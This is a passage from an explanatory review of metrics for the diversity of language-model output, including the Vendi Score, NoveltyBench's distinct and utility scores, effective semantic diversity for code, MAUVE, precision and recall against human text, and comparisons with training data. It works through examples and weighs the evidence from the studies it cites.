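The score also stays low if the embedding model gives all the answers a high similarity, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt with different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7 in one embedding model. At that similarity, 16 answers with 16 different ideas would score only 3.9. Karouzos and colleagues, who used a different embedding model, report that the score for 16 answers falls from about 3.4 to 1.8 during post-training. The fall is evidence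 of lost variety, but the 3.4 doesn't mean that the base model had only three or four ideas.

The score also depends on how the user defines "similar". Friedman and Dieng compared image captions by their shared word sequences, so their scores measure variety in wording. Five human captions of an image scored 4.88 on average, while five captions from a model that searched for the most probable sentences scored about 3. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* lists the Vendi Score among its semantic metrics but calculates it from shared word sequences.

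*emb-diversity* (2026) shows how much the choice of embedding model can matter. It scored samples of about 800 essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With embeddings that represent meaning, the human essays had a Vendi Score of 89.0 and the model essays 83.8. With embeddings that represent writing style, the scores were 3.3 and 1.57. The two embedding models have different scales, so these scores don't show that style varies less than meaning, but the relative gap between people and models was much wider for style. The mean distance for meaning was almost identical for the two groups, at 0.825 and 0.824, so it barely reflected the difference in their Vendi Scores.

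### Distortions in embeddings

All the embedding scores assume that texts with similar meanings lie close together and that other texts don't. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several reasons to doubt this. Ethayarajh found in 2019 that unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity inside language models. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity, and that standardising them brings similarities closer to human judgments.

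For example, the river metaphor at (0.8, 0.6) and the bread recipe at (0.6, −0.8) have a similarity of 0. Suppose the embedding model adds a third number, 2, to every text. The similarity becomes 4/5, or 0.8, and the Vendi Score of the two texts drops from 2 to 1.38, although neither text has changed. If the third number is large but varies with something such as length or formatting, two texts with the same meaning can end up far apart.

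Those two findings concern the representations of words inside language models, and the problem may be smaller in embedding models for whole texts. In the embedding model that Schaeffer and colleagues used, answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of only 0.11. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Steck and colleagues argue that cosine similarity can be an unreliable guide to meaning in learned embeddings generally. Only testing can show whether cosine similarity works well enough for measuring diversity.

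### Testing the scores against people

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity metrics by producing sets of answers with a known level of diversity and checking how well each metric recovered it. They used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt.

In one experiment, models wrote answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct-n, the simple word-sequence count, had a rank correlation with temperature of 0.76 to 0.91. Human ratings of diversity had lower correlations, from 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording, so a metric that tracks temperature well may not be measuring meaning.

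In the main experiment, crowd workers were asked to write five answers that differed as much as possible in content. Each worker then chose one of these answers and rephrased it five times. The first set has high content diversity and the second low, but the wording should vary in both. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between these ratings and the high or low label was 0.85 for stories, 0.63 for Reddit replies and 0.78 for prompts. Because the label has only two values, a score with many values can't correlate with it above about 0.87, so the result for stories is close to the maximum.

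The best automatic metric was the average cosine similarity between sentence embeddings from Sentence-BERT. Its correlations were 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68, compared with 0.57, 0.34 and 0.33 for distinct-n. Embeddings therefore captured much of the difference in meaning that word counts missed, but they did worse than people on every task.

Some of that success came from wording. Workers who rephrase an answer tend to reuse some of its words, and it is almost impossible to change a text's meaning without changing its words, so wording was still a clue to content. To remove this clue, Tevet and Berant sorted 6,000 sets by distinct-n and sampled equal numbers of sets with high and low content diversity from each part of the ranking. In the 3,000 sets that remained, distinct-n no longer predicted the label. The table shows the correlations before and after this step.

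| Metric | Stories | Reddit replies | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.53 → 0.00 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.60 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.35 |
| BERT trained to rate sentence similarity | 0.57 → 0.34 | 0.61 → 0.39 | 0.78 → 0.68 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.68 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.73 |

The neural metrics' correlations fell because these metrics respond partly to shared words, and the sampling had removed that signal. It also removed many easy cases, in which both the meaning and the words differed widely, so the remaining sets may have been harder. People could still tell them apart, however. On 200 sets per task from this subset, human ratings had correlations of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75 for Sentence-BERT.

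*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also notes that many low-diversity sets in this subset rephrase one specific, dramatic ending, which is less predictable to a base model than the typical endings in high-diversity sets. This affects the paper's own metric, which measures how predictable the answers are to a base model and doesn't use embeddings. On the binary tests, that metric was between 3.7% and 21.0% less accurate than Sentence-BERT.

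Stasaski and Hearst tested their entailment score on the 200 sets of Reddit replies. The confidence-weighted version had a correlation of 0.62 with the label, close to the 0.63 for human ratings and the 0.59 for Sentence-BERT. The margins of error overlap, so it's unclear which is best. Counting neutral pairs as diverse cut the correlation to 0.24. They also compared the scores with the human ratings instead of the label. Counting only entailments gave a correlation of −0.65, as strong as the full score's 0.64, while counting only contradictions gave 0.46. On this data, the classifier is most useful for spotting paraphrases, and detecting contradictions adds little.

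### Newer tests

In tests from 2025 and 2026, embedding metrics mostly measured diversity better than word counts did, but by amounts that depended on the task. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) had models write sets of sentences from given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o rated each set's diversity, and the researchers compared each metric with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. Embedding metrics agreed with GPT-4o on 72% to 81% of pairs, while Self-BLEU agreed on 48% to 53%, no better than guessing. The Vendi Score of order 0.5 beat average cosine similarity by one to four percentage points.

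GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute for human judges. It agreed with trained human annotators on 80.6% of 70 pairs, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The researchers also dropped pairs that GPT-4o rated almost equally, which makes the task easier. On a second dataset, where models explained why a statement makes no sense, Self-BLEU did as well as the embedding metrics.

Jain and colleagues had eleven annotators label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as meaningfully different or not. Cosine distance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the majority vote in the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 0.81. The correlation for vocabulary overlap was 0.63. Language models given a description of what counts as a difference for each type of task did best, at 0.90 to 0.94. Most of their advantage came from factual and random-choice questions. On questions with one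 correct answer, cosine distance reached only 0.43, probably because two answers can word the same fact differently. On creative writing it reached 0.79, better than two of the three language models. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so these differences are uncertain.

Comparisons of diversity metrics with human judgments of whole sets have given mixed results. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the Vendi Score matched the majority's view of which set of proposals was more diverse 87% of the time, more often than the other metrics it tested. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), cosine distance matched human raters' ranking of three training methods less closely than a diversity reward did. Three methods are too few to show much, and the paper designed the reward itself.

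Quality complicates all these comparisons. Tevet and Berant found in pilot studies that people give low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets, so they told raters to ignore quality. The short-story paper suggests that its ratings may have the same bias. Automatic metrics have the opposite bias. When Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of GPT-4-turbo's sentences, the average Vendi Score of order 0.5 rose slightly, from 2.67 to 2.72. Replacing half of each set with paraphrases correctly lowered it to 2.08.

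Embeddings also miss some differences that matter to experts. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether cosine distance could identify sets of mathematical solutions that used different approaches. None of the four embedding models tested, two general and two designed for computer code, allowed it to do so reliably beyond coarse surface differences. Two solutions to the same problem share its numbers, notation and final answer, so their embeddings may be close together even when one uses algebra and the other a diagram.

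## Counting answers that are both different and good

There are usually more ways to answer a prompt badly than well, so a score that measures only difference tends to reward a model for its mistakes. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 story prompts to 19 models and had GPT-4.1 mini grade the results. Under one style of prompt, Llama 2 7B, a base model, wrote the most varied stories, with an embedding distance of 80 out of 100, but their average grade was 24 out of 100. The assistant Tülu 3.1 8B wrote the best-graded stories, which scored 92 for quality and only 22 for distance.

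Since 2025, researchers have proposed scores that credit an answer only if it is both new and good. The scores differ in their criteria for treating two answers as the same and in how much weight they give to quality. That weight can determine whether large or small models look more diverse.

### When two answers count as the same

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines two answers as functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. By this definition, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent, even if their wording differs greatly.

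To apply this rule automatically, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100 pairs, it matched the human labels 79% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses real matches or reports false ones. The paper's appendix gives the same F1 but an accuracy of 71.0%, and describes choosing the classifier's cut-off on 100 pairs. Only 100 pairs were left out of training, so the cut-off was probably chosen on the same pairs used to measure accuracy, which would inflate the result.

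In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later tested the classifier on 100 pairs from a different set of prompts and found an accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 0.74. The classifier is accurate enough to compare averages over hundreds of prompts, but its result for any single prompt is unreliable.

NoveltyBench draws ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1. The first answer starts a group. The classifier compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups formed from the k answers drawn.

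### A user who may stop reading

A model could score ten out of ten on distinct_k by giving ten different nonsensical answers. NoveltyBench's second score, utility_k, therefore also measures quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, called patience, and otherwise stops. The benchmark sets p at 0.8.

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × sum over all i of pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

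Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i differs from every earlier answer and 0 if it repeats one, and uᵢ is its quality from 1 to 10. A reward model scores the quality, and the researchers converted its raw scores to that scale using grades that GPT-4 gave to 2,400 other answers. The factor pⁱ⁻¹ is the chance that the user gets as far as answer i. The fraction at the front divides by the number of answers the user can expect to read.

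Suppose a model gives three answers with qualities of 8, 8 and 6. The user always reads the first, reads the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.64, and so reads 2.44 answers on average. If all three differ, the utility is (8 + 6.4 + 3.84)/2.44, or about 7.5. If the second repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the utility falls to (8 + 3.84)/2.44, or about 4.9.

Earlier answers count more, so with ten answers the first carries 22% of the weight and the tenth 3%. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 out of 10.

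### What early-2025 models scored

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), questions with many correct answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out the requests that allow many good answers, and its choices agreed with human labels on 85 of 100 test prompts. Liu and colleagues later dropped eight of the handwritten prompts, four because they asked for several answers at once and four because they had at most one correct answer.

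The scores below come from models available in early 2025.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

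Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was barely above that of a single perfect answer repeated ten times. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of the 20 models tested, but so many were poor that its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, had the highest utility.

The NoveltyBench paper shows five GPT-4o answers to a question about the best car to buy in 2023, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the researchers answered the same question and named eight different cars. The researchers note that each person would probably name the same car if asked again, so it isn't obvious that a model should vary its advice. NoveltyBench still penalizes the repetition.

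The die prompt has a clearer standard because the answers can be compared with rolls of a fair die. GPT-4o's five printed rolls are 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. The score counts four different numbers out of five, but it doesn't measure how evenly the rolls are spread across the die's range. A fair die would land between 13 and 17 on all five rolls only about once in a thousand attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get more varied answers from three of the models. Rewording the prompt each time and telling the model to give every user a novel answer each helped only slightly. When the earlier answers were kept in the conversation and the model was asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the eight human writers. The models could therefore produce the alternatives, but users who each ask once would seldom see them.

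The public NoveltyBench leaderboard lists every count of different answers exactly 1 higher than the paper does, for example 3.88 instead of 2.88 for GPT-4o, so anyone quoting a count should check which source it comes from. A rerun in December 2025 supports the paper's counts. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* page, part of a collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, reports 2.62 for GPT-4o mini, against 2.65 in the paper and 3.65 on the leaderboard. The rerun's utility score for that model is 3.55, against 3.11 in the paper, because the rerun used a smaller reward model. Utility scores are comparable only when the same reward model produced them.

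### Programs that run

Computer programs can be judged without a classifier or a reward model, because running a program shows whether it works and what it does. Shypula and colleagues took 108 competitive programming problems and deleted the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input. For one prompt, the model has to write a function that receives a list of tuples, each containing four real numbers, and decide what to compute from them. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt.

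A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a value. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on every test input. The score is

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs written

Suppose a base model and an assistant each write 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs run, and all eight do different things, so its score is 8/32, or 0.25. The assistant writes 28 that run, but half of those repeat what the others do, so its score is 14/32, or 0.44.

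Validity is a weak requirement here, since a function that always returns 1 is valid and counts as different from one that always returns 2. But programs that crash add nothing to the score. Effective semantic diversity dropped at both very low and very high temperatures, whereas the base model still ranked as the most diverse by embedding distance.

Like the word counts, the score is biased by pool size. A model whose programs do only five different things with a given input scores at most 0.5 on ten programs and 0.1 on fifty. The number of valid programs differs from model to model, so Shypula and colleagues average over pairs when they compare only valid programs. Their pairwise formula counts a working program and a broken one as different, so two copies of one working program plus two broken programs would score 0.67, while four copies of the working program would score 0. This problem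 disappears when every program in the comparison is valid.

Stories have no test inputs, so GPT-4.1 mini rates their quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and each pair scores

quality(a) × quality(b) × (1 − similarity(a, b))

Two good stories, each rated 0.9, score 0.24 when their similarity is 0.7. Two poor stories, each rated 0.3, score only 0.08 even though their similarity is 0.1.

### Whether preference tuning helps

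Shypula and colleagues found that code from models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning had lower embedding distance than code from SFT models but higher effective semantic diversity. The first group's valid programs repeated one another more often, but there were so many more of them that the number of different valid programs was still higher.

Reinforcement learning has the largest gain over SFT, about 2.5 standard deviations, but all the comparisons behind that figure come from one model family, Tülu 3. The gain for DPO is 0.39 standard deviations and could be due to chance. Every kind of post-training beat the base models by a wide margin. Part of that margin comes from the format, since base models only continue text and often fail to produce a usable function.

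The paper reports the same pattern for stories, but its raw scores give much weaker support. In 12 comparisons between Tülu models trained with SFT and the same models after DPO, average effective diversity is 16.9 out of 100 for both, and the DPO version scores higher in six. The Tülu DPO models score higher than base models in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Meta's chat models, which are also preference-tuned, score lower in 10 of 12. So preference tuning can raise the number of good, different answers, but the effect depends on how the models are trained, and on stories DPO adds nothing to SFT on average.

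### Filling the space of valid answers

Liu and colleagues measure how close a set of answers comes to the best possible set of the same size:

diversity coverage = total quality of the different answers / highest total that many answers could reach

If three answers have qualities of 8, 8 and 6 and the second repeats the first, coverage is 14/30, or 47%. If all three differ, it is 22/30, or 73%. Unlike utility, coverage doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

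Some questions have a complete list of correct answers, such as the countries of North America. For these, coverage is the share of the list that the model produces. On 23 such questions, a model chosen at random averaged 92.7% and the best model 96.9%, so there was little difference between them.

Most prompts have no such list. For these, the denominator is 500 points, the total for fifty different answers that each score a full 10. Because nobody knows how many valid answers these prompts have, a coverage of 24% doesn't mean that the model found a quarter of them.

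The NoveltyBench leaderboard has no scores later than March 2025, but Liu and colleagues ran newer models on 200 of the benchmark's WildChat prompts. They told each model to list every answer it could and repeated the request until they had fifty answers.

| Model | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1–10) | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
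| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1 | 3.9 | 18.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.4 | 4.3 | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 2.4 | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4 | 4.2 | 12.0% |

The commercial models from 2026 wrote better answers than GPT-4o mini but not a greater number of different ones, and their coverage is only slightly higher. These counts aren't comparable with the 2.88 different answers that GPT-4o gave in NoveltyBench, because a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context. Across the 18 open models in the study, asking for a list instead of one answer at a time raised the average number of different answers from 13.7 to 27.8 out of fifty, but lowered their average quality from 4.9 to 3.7.

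Coverage is the most lenient of the combined scores because it has no minimum standard. The lowest quality rating is 1, so fifty different nonsense answers would get 50 out of 500 points, or 10%, which is more than Llama 3.2 1B scored. OLMo 2 1B, a very small model, had the highest coverage because it wrote many different answers of low quality.

A harmonic mean is stricter than an ordinary average because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers it combines. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2026) uses one to combine a quality score with the share of a text's n-grams that never appeared in the model's training data. A text with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets 0.18, compared with 0.5 from an ordinary average.

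### Why no single model was best

Of the 18 open models, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest coverage on the questions with fixed answers, Qwen3 14B on the handwritten NoveltyBench prompts and OLMo 2 1B on the WildChat prompts. For each WildChat prompt, Liu and colleagues called a model dominant if it beat the runner-up by at least 5%. No model was dominant on 30% of the prompts. On the rest, the dominant model varied widely, and more than five models were each dominant on at least 5% of prompts.

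The paper does not explain why, but one likely reason is that models reach similar totals in different ways, some by giving many weak answers and others by giving fewer but better ones, and each approach suits different prompts.

Always using OLMo 2 1B gives a coverage of 23.8%. Picking the best model for each prompt with hindsight would raise this to 33.0%, but some of that gain is luck, since hindsight favours whichever model's fifty answers happened to score well. For a fairer test, Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small classifier that reads a prompt and predicts which model will do best. On new prompts it reached 26.3%, a modest gain over always using OLMo 2 1B. When the models gave one answer at a time instead of a list, the same router scored 14.8%, below the 18.5% from always using the best single model.

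### Do larger models vary less?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are often less diverse than smaller ones in the same family. For Gemma 2, the number of different answers falls from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. Shypula and colleagues compare models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with models of 70 billion on code, and conclude that larger models have higher effective semantic diversity.

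The evidence for both conclusions has weaknesses. In NoveltyBench, Llama 405B varies more than Llama 70B, and GPT-4o varies more than GPT-4o mini. The advantage of large models on code is only 0.26 standard deviations, and among preference-tuned models alone, the advantage could be due to chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each score treats quality. Shypula and colleagues' story results show this for the assistant versions of Llama 3.1. Embedding distance falls from 48 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 29 for the 70-billion-parameter model, in line with NoveltyBench, but average quality rises from 37 to 69 and effective diversity from 6.0 to 11.3.

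The story formula multiplies the quality of both stories, so quality counts twice. Dividing each effective score by the square of the average quality gives a rough measure of how different the stories are: 0.43 for the small model and 0.23 for the large one. Multiplying these by quality once instead of twice gives 0.16 for both, which removes the large model's lead. Readers who think quality should count twice will prefer the large model, but the paper that introduced the formula gives no argument for that weight.

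The number of different answers also depends on how the model is asked. In NoveltyBench, which draws each answer separately, Llama 3.3 70B gives fewer than half as many different answers as Llama 3.1 8B, and its utility is also lower. When Liu and colleagues asked for lists, the gap was smaller, with 16.4 different answers out of fifty for the larger model and 18.9 for the smaller. The larger model had slightly higher coverage because its answers were better. Larger models may be able to give as many alternatives as smaller ones but be less likely to do so when asked for one answer at a time.

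Neither study isolates the effect of model size, because developers can also change the post-training between sizes. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B are different releases.

Shypula and colleagues also divide effective diversity by the number of parameters, and small models, down to about 500 million parameters, score much higher on this measure. This result is close to guaranteed, because a model with 70 billion parameters has almost nine times as many as one with 8 billion and would need almost nine times the effective diversity to match it. The comparison is still useful to someone generating thousands of programs as training data, for whom computing cost matters most. But it covers only 32 programs per prompt, and a small model may start repeating itself sooner.

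## Comparing model output with human writing and training data

A count such as 2.9 different answers out of ten can rank one model against another, but it doesn't show how varied the answers ought to be. To judge that, researchers compare the model's output with text that people wrote for the same task, the spread of answers across a group of people, or the text that the model learned from. If none of these is available, they can use a language model's probabilities instead.

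### Collections of human text

A model can differ from human writers by producing text that people would hardly ever write, or by never producing things that people do write. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, combine both errors in one score:

1. Collect several thousand human texts and a similar number from the model.
2. Compute an embedding of each text and sort all the texts into clusters.
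3. Count the share of human texts (P) and of model texts (Q) in each cluster.
4. Mix the two sets of shares, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and compute the KL divergence of P from R and of Q from R.
5. Vary λ from 0 to 1, plot exp(−KL(Q|R)) against exp(−KL(P|R)), leaving aside a scaling constant, and take the area under the curve.

Without the mixture, the result would be infinite whenever a cluster contained human text but no model text. MAUVE scores lie between 0 and 1, and only identical distributions score 1.

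A low MAUVE score doesn't show whether a model's output is too narrow or too broad. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) demonstrates this with news articles. The reference set contains world news and sport. One test set is too narrow, with only world news, and another is too broad, adding business and science to the reference topics. MAUVE gives the two almost the same score. If each topic forms one cluster and the topics in each set are equally common, the narrow set has KL(Q|R) = 0.29 and KL(P|R) = 0.14 at λ = 0.5, and the broad set has the same values swapped. The two curves are mirror images, so the areas under them are equal.

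Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore report two numbers, using a method from research on image generators:

1. They take 4,000 human texts and 4,000 model texts and compute their embeddings.
2. Around each human text they draw a ball that just reaches its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Together these balls mark out the region of human writing.
3. They mark out the region of model writing in the same way, using the model's texts.
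4. Precision is the share of model texts that fall inside the human region. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside the model region.

Suppose the texts lie along a line, with human texts at 0, 10, 20 and 40 and model texts at 8, 10, 12 and 15, and the ball around each text reaches its nearest neighbour from the same source. The human region runs from −10 to 60 and contains all four model texts, so precision is 100%. The model region runs from 6 to 18 and contains only the human text at 10, so recall is 25%.

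Both numbers depend on the size of the balls. If each ball reaches the third-nearest neighbour, the model region runs from 1 to 22 and recall doubles to 50% with the same texts. Outliers can also distort the scores. The ball around the human text at 40 reaches as far as 60, so a model text at 55 would count as human-like even though no human text is near it. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that the scores settle at around 3,000 samples, so the method needs thousands of human texts of the right kind.

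### The range of sentence structures

Guo and colleagues applied this method to grammar by replacing the embeddings with distances between dependency trees, computed with the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. They then compared stories by six assistants of about 7 billion parameters with stories by Reddit users. Story writing is the most open-ended of the five tasks in their benchmark.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
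|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.47% | 75.27% |
| Falcon | 99.63% | 75.00% |
| Mistral | 99.20% | 65.87% |
| OLMo | 99.73% | 39.40% |
| Gemma | 99.07% | 37.97% |
| Llama | 99.20% | 35.20% |

Precision above 99% means almost every sentence the models wrote has a structure close to one that a person used. Llama's recall of 35% means about two-thirds of the human sentences have structures with no close match in Llama's stories. The models write normal English sentences but use a narrower range of structures than the Reddit users do.

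Precision is less informative than recall here because human sentences vary widely, so the balls around them are large and a model's sentences can easily fall inside one. Recall doesn't account for frequency, so a single unusual sentence from the model can cover a structure that people use often. A model could therefore have high recall and still write mostly one kind of sentence.

Guo and colleagues interpret low recall as a limited capacity to reproduce human variety. But they measured recall only for text the models wrote at a temperature of 0.6, and a structure missing from a few thousand sentences could appear in a larger sample. The temperature probably isn't the main cause of the low recall, because in a separate test the models' syntactic diversity did not rise consistently with temperature.

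Llama, Gemma and OLMo, the three models with the lowest recall, were trained on data that their developers had filtered heavily for quality, privacy and safety. Qwen's developers filtered only for quality. Guo and colleagues suggest that heavy filtering reduces diversity. This is plausible, but a comparison of six models that also differ in many other ways can't establish it.

The paper also lists part-of-speech patterns that it describes as frequent in human sentences and missing from the models' text. One is verb, preposition, determiner, noun, as in "picking up the pieces". This pattern is very unlikely to be missing entirely, since "walked into the room" also has it. The table's caption gives a more believable explanation, that the patterns come from human sentences whose whole trees had no close match. The models overuse other patterns, such as those in "her voice soft" and "its feathers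 stained with blood".

This method needs human texts written for the same task and a good parser for the language, but not access to the model's weights.

### Groups of people

The Reddit stories have many authors, and a single human author would probably have low recall against them too, so low recall doesn't show that a model is less varied than a person. Low recall matters more if someone wants to use a model in place of a group of people, for example to answer a survey.

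*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tests language models as substitutes for human research participants. It distinguishes variation within a person, who may answer the same question differently each time, from variation between people. A group whose members all share one vague idea can give answers as varied as a group whose members hold firm but conflicting ideas, so the overall spread of answers can't separate the two kinds of variation.

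For comparison they used an earlier experiment in which people chose, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person chose twice per word. Internal variation is the difference between one person's two choices, on a scale of perceived colour difference. Population variation is the average difference between choices by different people. The score for a word is

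d = average over people of |internal − population| / √2

which is the distance from the line on a graph where the two kinds of variation are equal. A word with internal variation of 10 for everyone and population variation of 40 scores 21.2. Across all the words, people scored 15.82, and they differed more from one another than from themselves.

Murthy and colleagues then simulated 150 people with each of ten 7-billion-parameter models. The models formed five pairs, each with one "aligned" model, which had gone through preference tuning on human or AI feedback, and one with less of this training or none. To make the simulated people differ, they raised the temperature to 1.5 or 2.0, or put text before the question. This text was a persona (with a race, gender, home town, age and job), an unrelated passage, or an unrelated passage with its words scrambled.

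No model reached the human score, although the researchers had to exclude two models for giving too many invalid answers. Aligned models scored 0.495 lower on average, which is small next to the human score of 15.82 if both figures are on the same scale. The Gemma pair was an exception when the temperature varied. Unrelated and scrambled text raised diversity more than personas did.

Raising the temperature could not have created a group of different individuals, because every simulated person would still be the same model with the same prompt. Two answers from one simulated person would differ, on average, as much as answers from two simulated people.

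Another weakness of the formula as printed is that it takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging, so chance differences don't cancel out. Suppose everyone picks at random between two colours that are 40 apart. Half the people pick the same colour twice and have an internal variation of 0, and the other half have 40, while the population variation is 20. Everyone is 20 away from the population figure, so the score is 14.1, close to the human result, even though all these people have identical associations. A high score is therefore weak evidence of real differences between individuals. The models' low scores are harder to attribute to random noise, which would have raised them.

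In a second task, people and models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical clustering model estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. Among people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models scored far lower, and few showed more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Alignment lowered the probability by 0.079. A few non-aligned models reached the human level on this task, although the paper's summary states that no model reached human-like diversity.

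This approach needs data from people who answered the same questions as the models, and who answered them twice for the colour score. The human data came from participants in the United States or from researchers based there. The tasks also differed slightly, since people clicked on colours and models typed colour codes.

### Training data

A model trained on text that differs from the human sample may produce less varied writing than that sample, even if it lost no variety in training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing base models with their own training data. But a sample of training text usually contains only one continuation of any given opening, so researchers cannot directly measure its per-prompt diversity.

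Their estimator gets round this by pooling similar openings. It builds on the Vendi Score:

1. Take n pairs, each made up of an opening and its continuation.
2. Compute the similarity between every two openings, and between every two continuations.
3. Multiply the two similarities, so that two pairs count as alike only if both their openings and their continuations are alike.
4. Divide the Vendi Score of the pairs by the Vendi Score of the openings alone.

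The division removes the variety that comes from the openings. Suppose a sample has two copies of the opening "Time is a" and two of an unrelated opening. The Vendi Score of the openings is 2. If all four continuations are completely different, the score of the pairs is 4, and the result is 4/2 = 2 continuations per opening. If the model always continues the same opening in the same way, the score of the pairs is 2, and the result is 2/2 = 1.

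This works only if some openings resemble each other. With n unrelated openings, both Vendi Scores equal n and the result is 1, no matter how varied the continuations are.

In the main experiment, Wu and Farnia took three-token openings and their two-token continuations from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo models with about 1 billion parameters each. The models continued the same openings using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token; nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.9; and plain sampling from the full distribution. The table shows the scores for 20,000 pairs, with the shortfall from the training data in brackets.

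| Text | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Plain sampling | 297.3 (−12%) | 241.8 (−8%) | 238.5 (−8%) |
| Nucleus sampling | 287.3 (−15%) | 232.2 (−12%) | 229.6 (−12%) |
| Greedy decoding | 218.9 (−35%) | 176.4 (−33%) | 179.4 (−31%) |

Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling discard unlikely tokens, so some loss of diversity is inevitable. The loss under plain sampling is more interesting, because a model that had perfectly learned its training distribution would show none.

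A word count supports the result. The effective number of country names is 54.4 in OLMo's 20,000 training continuations, 41.9 under plain sampling and 26.9 under greedy decoding. "UK" and "United States" make up about 40% of country mentions under greedy decoding, but under 13% in the training data.

For OLMo-3-7B, the measured gap between model output and training data grows with the sample size. The training data's score rises from 86.9 with 2,500 pairs to 339.2 with 20,000, while the score for plain sampling rises from 81.8 to 298.4, so the shortfall doubles from 6% to 12%. Neither curve has levelled off, so the true gap may be larger than 12%. Wu and Farnia prove that the estimator's average value is too low on a finite sample and rises as the sample grows.

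The scores also depend on how the researcher measures similarity. OLMo's training data scores 338.6 with the default settings, 49.7 with another embedding model and 2.7 with plain cosine similarity. The training data scores higher than the model's output in all three cases, but none of these scores is a count of possible continuations. The training data also scores higher in all 27 tests with longer texts, although the gap narrows when the opening is longer. After a 32-token opening, OLMo's 16-token continuations under plain sampling score only 1.5% below the training data. The gap remains in larger models. With plain sampling, Pythia scores 11% below the training data at 2.8 billion parameters and 10% below at 6.9 billion.

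Part of the gap could come from how the researchers chose the reference text. They used only the openings of paragraphs with at least 500 characters, whereas the models learned from text of every kind. A three-token opening doesn't indicate that a long paragraph should follow.

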